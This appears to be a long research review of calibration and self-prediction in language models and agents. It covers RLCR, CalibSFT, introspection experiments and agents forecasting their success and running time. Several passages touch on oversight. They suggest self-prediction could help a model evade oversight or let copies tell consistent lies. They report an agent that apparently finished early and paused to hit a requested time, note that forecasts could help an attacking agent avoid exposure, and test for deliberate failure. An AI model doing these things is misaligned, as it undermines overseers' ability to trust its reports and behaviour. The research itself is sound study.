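In these tests, RLCR improved discrimination for every model, though by very different amounts, and lowered the Llama model's accuracy by seven points. In theory, the reward gives a model no reason to sacrifice accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee that a real model will learn both skills equally well with limited training.

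Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). Their mathematics questions and training setup both differed from Lee and Lee's, and either difference could explain why the results disagree. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Its confidence changed about a quarter as much as its accuracy, similar to the ratio of 0.30 for the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained on general-knowledge questions.

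Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence values a model gives before training. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only score what a model produces, and it pushes the model towards each value in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If a model almost never gives a confidence of 30%, training has few chances to reward it for doing so when 30% would be right.

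Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of answers at each confidence level. The model learns the confidence given to wrong answers but not their reasoning. Across 16 sets of questions, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for RLCR and four other methods, with similar accuracy.

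An earlier result from Damani and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Before training one model on mathematics, they fine-tuned it on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. Its AUROC on mathematics reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR without this step. But its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was lower, at 43.8% compared with 50.9%, possibly because the fine-tuning had made it forget some of what it knew.

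Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that models trained with RLCR and a related method kept repeating a handful of confidence values. Many answers therefore get the same confidence, which makes it harder to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They argue that a better reward can't fix this as long as the model has to write its confidence as a number. They reserve two symbols in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate the confidence from the probability the model gives to each. The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly. This method had the best accuracy and calibration in their tests on mathematics and programming. CalibSFT's results suggest that written confidence can also improve if the model starts with a wider range of values.

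Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had already trained models to write their confidence without using reinforcement learning. Their training loss is the average of the Brier penalties for every number from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability that the model would write that number. On HotpotQA, this reduced calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

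Some methods achieve a low calibration error by keeping every forecast close to the overall accuracy. On one set of medical-image questions, *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.70 for such a method and 0.88 to 0.93 for its own. On another set, where the models were right only about 20% of the time, no method did better than guessing. These findings are a reason for caution about a result from Wu and colleagues. Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics, matched the calibration error of the much more accurate Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on obscure factual questions, but a model that gets most such questions wrong can be fairly well calibrated by giving low confidence to all of them.

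A separate model trained to judge the answers is sometimes better than RLCR at spotting errors. In Lee and Lee's mathematics tests, such a judge had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.83 for the two Qwen models, compared with 0.58 and 0.76 for RLCR. On unfamiliar subjects its AUROCs fell to 0.51 and 0.57, below RLCR's 0.54 and 0.66. Damani and colleagues saw the same reversal after training on mathematics. Their separate classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, compared with RLCR's 0.67, but 0.55 elsewhere, compared with RLCR's 0.60. They suggest that RLCR may carry over better because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence, so the confidence can draw on what the network computed while answering.

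## Models trained to predict their next response

A model that can use its own computation when making a forecast about itself has information that an outside observer lacks, even one with the same records of its behaviour. Researchers call this privileged access. It is difficult to detect in forecasts of correctness, because some questions are hard for every model. Binder and colleagues instead looked for it in forecasts of what a model would output, including arbitrary choices such as which animal it would name next.

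### Training on recorded replies

In one item, the model sees a list of countries (Laos, Peru, Fiji) and has to name the next one. It answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask what the second character of its reply to that prompt would be, and the correct forecast is "o". The model has to give its forecast without writing out any reasoning first, because otherwise it could write "Togo" and read off the letter.

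Binder and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to predict properties of their own responses. The training questions came from six sets of tasks and the test questions from six others, but both covered the same properties. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, then be tested on predicting the second character of the animal it would name next in a list.

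| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of an outside model trained on the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 0.8 points below GPT-3.5 itself |

Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After training, the two stronger models were right about half the time, which is well above random guessing because a letter or word has many possible values. The gains were uneven, and GPT-4o still did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the third word of its reply.

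### Comparing a model with an outsider

A model could get better at predicting itself just by learning general rules from examples of its behaviour, such as that it often repeats the last item in a list. An outside model could learn the same rules from the same examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o to predict Llama, using the same number of examples and mix of tasks as in Llama's own training. They collected these examples after that training, which had slightly changed Llama's behaviour, so GPT-4o learned from more up-to-date examples than Llama had.

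GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself. A difference in general ability could explain one of these results but not both.

More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Another possible explanation was the wording of the training questions, which addressed the outside model as "you" while describing a different model's behaviour. When the researchers replaced "you" with "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy. To check whether training had simply made the models more predictable, the researchers chose test prompts on which replies were about as varied before and after training,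 and the results held.

The models also seemed to learn how likely they were to give different replies, although their records didn't include this information. The records contained one reply to each prompt, produced with the randomness of the model's word choice turned off. With randomness on, a model might name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%. It should then forecast a 70% chance that the second character of its reply will be "a". On lists of animals, self-prediction training cut the average gap between Llama's forecast and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 on the researchers' scale, while training to predict another model cut it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

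### Changing the behaviour

The other test for privileged access is whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour does. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. This also changed GPT-4o's replies to prompts outside the new training set. The new training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour.

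Suppose the model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China". It will forecast "h" as the second character if its forecasts follow its current behaviour, but still forecast "o" if they depend on what it learned about its old behaviour.

On prompts where GPT-4o's reply had changed, 35.4% of its forecasts matched its new behaviour and 21.7% matched the old. The difference was largest when it predicted whether it would take a particular ethical stance, such as choosing the more wealth-seeking option. Of those forecasts, 76% matched the new behaviour and 24% the old. A yes-or-no forecast has to match one or the other, so guessing would give 50%. For the third character of the reply, the figures were 24.9% and 18.3%. GPT-4's results were similar overall, and GPT-3.5's were weaker.

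The forecasts therefore only partly followed the change. The test is also less direct than the comparison with an outside model, because it assumes that such a model could not have inferred the new behaviour from the same 1,000 replies.

### Where self-prediction failed

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out its second letter, "u", both in the single pass through the network that produces its forecast.

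Binder and colleagues had no success with longer replies. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. A model writes such a reply one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each token, so it probably can't simulate the whole reply in one pass, which would explain the result.

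The advantage over outsiders also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common result. But GPT-4o, trained to make the same prediction about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time.

The training did not clearly improve models' performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves, though they did improve on one task that resembled the training. Blandfort and Pawar later found that self-prediction training did not carry over broadly to models' descriptions of their general tendencies.

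### Predicting oneself without observing oneself

Binder and colleagues call their result introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can predict it, and attributes this to the model's access to the concepts it has learned. But Lindsey argues that the result does not show that models are aware of their own processing, which would require an internal representation of their own state. A model with an impulse to say "love", for example, would also have to represent the fact that it was thinking about love.

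Self-simulation needs no such representation. The model can choose a word in the usual way and then take one more step to find its second letter. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly hold that simulation would give a model privileged access without any monitoring of its own states. Lindsey also describes an earlier study in which the mechanism a model uses to distinguish names it knows from names it does not seemed to work separately from the ones that retrieve facts about the person or thing named. A model may therefore be able to report whether it knows something without examining the knowledge itself.

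A model may need only to simulate a short reply to forecast it, so a correct forecast of what a model will say is weak evidence that the model can also explain why it gave that reply.

### Similarity as a rival explanation

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned whether a model needs privileged access to predict itself well. A model resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model. If models are generally good at predicting others that resemble them, each will predict itself best, even without privileged access.

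Researchers tested 21 open models that had no self-prediction training on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they calculated which sentence the model was more likely to produce, and by how much. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

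The models were good at identifying the grammatical sentence by either method. But their answers were only weakly correlated with their own probabilities, at no more than 0.25, and about as strongly with those of very similar models. After accounting for similarity between models, Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. The result was the same when models chose between two possible next words, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no correct answer could make all the models agree.

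These findings are consistent with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. But they suggest that the earlier study needed a comparison between more similar models. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, which could explain why Llama predicted Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o did. A stricter test would be to train a model nearly identical to Llama on records of Llama's behaviour. If that model did as well as Llama, similarity would be enough to explain the result. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or other tasks might still show privileged access.

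A model can also appear to know its internal state by using clues in the text. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same request and sentence.

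Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models. When the researchers changed one set of labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

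### Self-prediction without training for it

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for privileged access in models that had received no special training, using four kinds of task:

- forecasting a particular word near the start of a reply;
- forecasting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would favour after reasoning about it;
- identifying which of several similar prompts had produced one of its replies;
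- writing clues to a secret word for another copy of itself to guess.

Averaged over the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.021). No model was best at every task, and every model scored above 90% on the clue game, which was too easy to separate them. Unlike in Binder and colleagues' experiment, the outside models had not been trained on records of the model they were predicting, so they may have done worse simply because they were unfamiliar with its typical behaviour. The comparison also did not account for similarity between models.

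The dilemmas tested whether a model could anticipate the result of a long chain of reasoning. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They had a model reason step by step through each dilemma ten times, then averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. They also asked it for an immediate answer and for a forecast of what it would conclude after reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the forecast was much closer to the reasoned conclusion than the immediate answer was.

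This goes beyond the one-word replies that Binder and colleagues' models could forecast, but it may not require the model to foresee its own reasoning. The distance measure heavily penalises confident wrong answers. If asking for a forecast only made the model more cautious, the model could score better without knowing what its reasoning would conclude.

Naphade and colleagues also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning teaches self-prediction as a by-product. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to produce randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its reply. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be. It had learned to predict the assigned words, even though its training had never included such questions. Their explanation is that when a model learns an answer to a prompt, it also comes to associate that answer with questions about the prompt.

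That may partly explain why GPT-4o's forecasts changed after it trained on Claude's replies. A question about a hypothetical reply contains the original prompt, so training a model on how to answer prompts can also affect its forecasts. The Qwen experiment made this especially easy because the researchers restricted the model's output to the 50 assigned words. The model could be right even if it ignored the question about itself and just answered the prompt. GPT-4o had to name a property of its reply, which takes at least one more step.

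### When outsiders do as well

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of questions, many about how a change to a prompt would affect a model's answer. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would not change. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a small programming task would use at least one function from a list of common built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

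Zeng and colleagues trained three open models by reinforcement learning, scoring each model's predictions against its recorded behaviour. All three improved on new material. Reinforcement learning on one type of question often improved predictions on others, whereas fine-tuning on the same data did not do so reliably.

Zeng and colleagues then had the trained models predict one another. Qwen3-8B was better than Llama-3.1-8B at predicting how likely an edit was to change Llama's answer. But Qwen and a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, had an advantage in predicting themselves. They conclude that a forecaster's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

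These results suggest that self-knowledge helps most with short, arbitrary choices. An outsider has little basis for predicting which animal Llama will name next, but it can more easily learn what kinds of pushback or misleading statement tend to change a model's answer, because many models have similar weaknesses. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) reviews the dispute over introspection and calls it unresolved. Geiping instead trained models to report checkable facts about their internal workings. Some models send each piece of text through a few of many specialised parts, called experts. Geiping's models learned to name the highest-ranked expert for a given word. The training answers came from the model's current state at every step, because old answers can become wrong as the model changes.

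The models' reports of which expert ranked first did not clearly show that they were reading their own states. Sometimes two experts were almost tied, and tiny rounding differences decided which ranked first even though the text was identical. In these cases, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which ranked first. They may instead have learned which experts usually handle a word in that context. However, when Geiping deliberately changed the expert, most of the models' reports were right more often than chance, which suggests that they had some access to the actual choice.

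### What an overseer gains

Llama's forecasts of whether it will give in to a user may be useful to an overseer whatever they were based on, so the overseer does not need to settle this dispute. But GPT-4o's forecasts were slightly better, so Llama's self-knowledge gave the overseer nothing that an outside model could not. The remaining benefit of using Llama's forecasts is that the overseer does not have to train and run a second model.

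One advantage of the outside model is that training it does not change the model being overseen. Another is that it can't make its forecasts come true by changing that model's behaviour. A model that predicts itself well might also find it easier to evade oversight. Binder and colleagues warn that separate copies of a model could tell consistent lies if each could work out what the others would say, although the training in their experiments did not improve coordination between copies.

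Privileged access would matter most where an outsider has too few records to learn from, such as in unusual situations. The overseer would have no equally good outside forecast to compare with the model's own, and could check the model's forecast only by seeing what the model did. This is easy for short, harmless prompts, but Binder and colleagues point out that an overseer could simply run the model on these instead of asking for a forecast. Forecasts are more useful when a trial would be slow, expensive or dangerous, but those cases usually involve the longer behaviour that the models in their study could not predict.

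Zeng and colleagues ran preliminary tests of whether self-reports help people find weaknesses in a model or improve their prompts. The reports sometimes contained useful ideas to try, but the benefits were small and depended on the setting. The researchers advise checking any self-report against the model's behaviour before acting on it, and warn that an unreliable report can be worse than none.

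## Agents forecasting whether they will complete a task

An agent fixing a bug probably can't simulate its whole attempt in advance, the way a model may when it forecasts a one-word reply. It has to estimate its chance of success from how hard the task looks and, once it has started, from how the work is going.

### Forecasts before starting

Barkan and colleagues tested models that had no special training in forecasting. They showed each model 1,140 short Python programming tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The instructions warned that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the tasks separately from making the forecasts, and the researchers checked its code with tests. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the task before giving its forecast.

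Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Llama and GPT models with higher scores on general tests were no better at forecasting. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but most of them were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

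### Learning from paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues' next experiment most closely matches the human experiments on outcome feedback. Each model played a contractor who received nine offers of programming work in sequence. It stated its chance of success on each task, then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The earlier offers, decisions, programs and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them, although its weights did not change.

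The researchers drew the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a sequence of nine, so half the offers were solvable. They adjusted the selection slightly for two models released later. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

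Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how often it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the ninth offer than on the first. But every model's average forecast of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though it couldn't complete half the tasks.

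Discrimination improved only slightly in most models, and it got worse in several of the smaller ones. The extra profit came mainly from declining more work. Suppose a model can complete five of ten tasks, and four of those are among the five it rates most likely to succeed. If it accepts all ten, it breaks even. If a few failures make it more cautious and it accepts only the five it rates highest, it completes four, fails one and earns $3, even though its ranking of the tasks has not changed. Feedback also changed confidence more than discrimination in many of the human experiments.

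Nearly all of each model's decisions could be reproduced by a rule that accepted offers when its forecast was above a certain probability and declined them otherwise. The models were averse to risk, so a modest fall in confidence could lead them to decline many more offers. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made reasonable decisions given their estimates, but lost money because the estimates were too high.

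However, the models received more than outcomes. Their instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more judicious, and they saw their total profit after every offer. Some may have become cautious by following this advice. They also saw results only for the contracts they accepted, so a model that wrongly declined one had no way to find out.

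The tasks were also unusually clear-cut, because each task had been either solved by all the models or failed by all of them. A model could sort them by general difficulty without knowing its own particular strengths.

Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack could use better forecasts to avoid actions that were likely to fail and expose it. They think overconfidence limited this risk in the models they tested.

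### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents forecast their success more accurately as they work on a task and learn more about it. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task, and estimated its chance of success after every call.

Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at telling success from failure. Their confidence then rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, and late in the work they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure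 after submitting their work than after their first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues compared forecasts made before and after an agent worked on 100 harder software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, made the forecasts. Before the work, it could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it also saw the finished patch. In a further condition, it had to search the patch for bugs before giving its estimate.

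| Model | Tasks completed | Average forecast before | After | After bug search | AUROC before | After | After bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary forecasts made after it, although the forecaster had less information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the forecaster's confidence. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. After the work, an agent that saw a sensible-looking patch estimated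 82%, but the patch failed.

The bug search made every model less overconfident, but it did not always help separate working patches from failing ones. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so an overseer could have got the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. A larger drop for failing patches would be more useful, but the sample was again too small to rule out chance.

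Drops in confidence partway through an attempt did little to predict whether it would fail. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Confidence fell by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so an overseer who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that went on to succeed. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Claude models became more confident as they worked. The results may differ because those models judged their own work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in unfinished work.

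*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were much better at judging finished work than at predicting success midway. Five open models used web searches to answer difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. The AUROC of their confidence averaged 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, and confidence averaged 77% although only 31% of attempts succeeded.

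Li and colleagues attribute the poor early forecasts to changes of direction. An agent might give a low forecast because its current search is failing, then abandon that search and find the answer another way. In one set of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction, and attempts averaged 8.5 changes. On command-line tasks, where actions alter files and are harder to undo, agents changed direction less often, and forecasts made halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

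The type of task may also explain why final confidence was more informative here than in the experiment with patches. An agent that finds a web page matching every clue in a question has good evidence that its answer is right, while an agent that can read a patch but not run it has much less evidence that the patch works.

### Forecasts of how long a task will take

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three newer agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from science questions to training a small model. It then gave each agent the same tasks in separate sessions, with no time limit.

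| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

The agents mostly overestimated how long tasks would take, the reverse of the human planning fallacy. But their forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones.

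In a preliminary study, two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could barely forecast how long they would take on programming tasks. Both forecast around an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its running times averaged 85, so it looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes, but its running times averaged 17.5. Opus was not much better than GPT-5.5 at forecasting individual tasks, but its usual forecast happened to be close to its usual running time.

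Forecasting a running time is also a different skill from working for a set time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Astra sometimes managed this by waiting; in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, it appeared to finish and then paused until the time was up. An agent that can wait could also make its forecast of its running time come true, which is a good reason to collect forecasts and running times in separate sessions.

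### Training early forecasts on the final result

None of these agents was trained to forecast its own success. Hathidara trained an agent to do so, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The agent performed tasks in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

Suppose the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. It states its chance of success with every action, such as opening a cupboard. When the attempt ends, the training program labels every step with the result: 1 for success, 0 for failure. The reward for a stated confidence *c* is

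1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is the label. This applies the Brier reward for single answers to a whole sequence of forecasts. If the attempt fails after thirty steps, a first-step confidence of 0.8 earns 0.36 and one of 0.2 earns 0.96.

Training the forecasts does not require working out which action caused a failure. Over many attempts, the rewards push the first-step forecast towards the share of attempts that succeed from similar starting points. The delay does less harm than in the beer-ordering game, because the training program records every forecast and waits for the result. But chance has more effect between the first and last steps of a long attempt, so early forecasts need more examples.

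Training the actions is less precise. In the live version, the agent attempts each task six times, and the program adjusts every step according to

(*Y* − average success of the six attempts) + (*r* − average *r*),

where *r* is the step's reward, made up mainly of the score for its confidence. The first half gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit, including actions that wasted time. The formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation that pushed forecasts to extremes in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

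### Easy tasks, late steps and promising attempts

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts by the untrained agent. The model learned to state a confidence at each recorded step, but its own actions had no effect. The table gives the AUROC of the forecasts on new recordings.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and output length alone | Trained, after removing the effect of both |
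|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted the outcome better than the trained agent's confidence did. The formula works because successful attempts tend to end early, so late steps usually come from failed attempts. But after Hathidara removed the effect of step number and length, the trained agent's forecasts were still informative, while the untrained agent's were close to chance.

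The untrained scores also understate how well the agent could forecast, because it often left out the confidence figure and Hathidara counted each omission as 50%. On the steps where it gave a figure, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. Even without training the agent, an overseer could have predicted success better in all three environments by ignoring its stated confidence and measuring how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words.

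The choice of scoring rule made little difference. Six rules gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, too close to tell apart. One of the six, the absolute difference, rewards exaggerated forecasts, but AUROC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

A high forecast can be right because the task is easy, the step comes at a favourable point in the attempt, or this particular attempt is going well. Hathidara used several comparisons to separate these reasons. Averaging the forecasts for each task and then comparing tasks shows whether the forecasts distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty. Comparing those attempts at the same step number also removes the effect of timing, which isolates the agent's ability to identify promising attempts. Hathidara also analysed the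 first three steps alone, where the step number predicts success no better than chance.

These comparisons need several attempts at each task, which only the live training provided. Hathidara trained four agents in ALFWorld with slightly different rewards and tested them on 128 new tasks.

| AUROC in ALFWorld | Untrained | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts in the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
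| First step only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Comparing tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Comparing attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Comparing attempts at the same task and step number | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

The trained agents recognised earlier which tasks they would fail. In a check with the randomness of its word choice turned off, the untrained agent gave itself exactly a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. After seeing the results of an action or two, it could rank tasks well by how likely it was to complete them, and training let it do some of this at the first step. The ranking itself improved reliably in only one of the four agents.

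Hathidara had chosen in advance to test whether the agents became better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. None of the agents reliably did. But only 15 to 20 tasks per agent had both successes and failures, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

The training method helps explain this result. If the agent fails all six attempts at a task, every step has the label 0, and training lowers its confidence from the first step on. The agent learns that the task is hard, but not how a good attempt differs from a bad one. Hathidara chose training tasks that the agent sometimes completed, but all six attempts could still end the same way by chance.

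### How much of the calibration was the base rate

Live training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Although the untrained agent completed 20% of its attempts, only 5.7% of its steps were in successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. Its average confidence was 48%, compared with between 8% and 16% for the four trained agents.

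Always forecasting the base rate would give a Brier score of about 0.05 over all steps, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. In the first three steps, where about one in five forecasts came from an attempt that succeeded, the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, slightly better than the score of about 0.16 that a constant forecast would give.

The reward itself may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. To stop the agents from stating only 0% or 100%, two versions added a bonus of 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), which is largest at 50%. With this bonus added to the ordinary Brier reward, the best forecast for a true probability *p* is no longer *p* but

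(*p* + 0.2) / 1.4.

An agent certain of failure should then state 14%. Both agents trained with the bonus averaged 16% confidence. The other two agents, which instead received a bonus for differing from the average forecast for the task, averaged 8% and 9%.

After training, the ALFWorld agents completed between 19% and 20% of their attempts, about the same as before, so there was no sign that they had learned to fail on purpose to make their forecasts correct.

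### A partial exception in TextWorld

Live training in TextWorld improved the agent's ability to tell attempts at the same task apart, but only near the start of an attempt. The AUROC for this ability rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not improve over whole attempts.

All attempts at a task begin with the same description, so the gain at the first step can't come from anything the agent has seen. But the agent states its confidence just after choosing its first action, so it may have learned to recognise a good first action.

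It isn't clear that the reward for good forecasts produced this improvement. Hathidara trained another agent without that reward, and at a comparable point in training it was no worse at distinguishing, in the first three steps, attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. The main agent also now completed 26% of its attempts, up from 15%, so its forecasts were about a more capable agent than at the start of training.

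Other tests were inconclusive. A model with twice as many parameters improved its AUROC in ALFWorld from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. In WebShop, the live agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its attempts both before and after training, which was too few successes to judge its forecasts. Each live result comes from a single training run on a model far weaker than the ones Barkan and colleagues or Kaddour and colleagues tested. A stronger agent would succeed more often and might learn more about what a good attempt looks like.

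### Deciding when to hand a task to a person

An overseer can use forecasts to decide which work to leave to an agent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats this as a comparison of costs. If a mistake costs *m*, a person's time costs *h*, and the person always gets the task right, the agent should hand over when its chance of success is below

1 − *h*/*m*.

If a mistake costs $100 and handing a task to a person costs $20 of their time, an agent should keep only tasks it has at least an 80% chance of completing. The agent will keep tasks it should hand over if it is overconfident, and waste the person's time if it is underconfident.

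This rule would do badly if applied directly to the forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. Before starting work, Gemini gave itself a 99% chance of success on average, so it would have kept nearly all the tasks and failed 78% of them. Correcting the forecasts would prevent this but might not save any work. A standard correction cut the calibration error of GPT's forecasts after the work from 0.42 to 0.01, but left their AUROC at 0.58. Corrected forecasts that separate successes from failures so poorly would mostly lie fairly close to the 35% success rate, so a person following the rule would have to take over almost every task.

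Hathidara's training made it somewhat easier to identify early steps from attempts that would succeed. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and between 56% and 66% afterwards. The figures after training are well above the agent's overall success rate of 20%, but still too low for the 80% rule. Within this top group, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success, so Hathidara recommends treating high forecasts as a single group rather than relying on the very highest.

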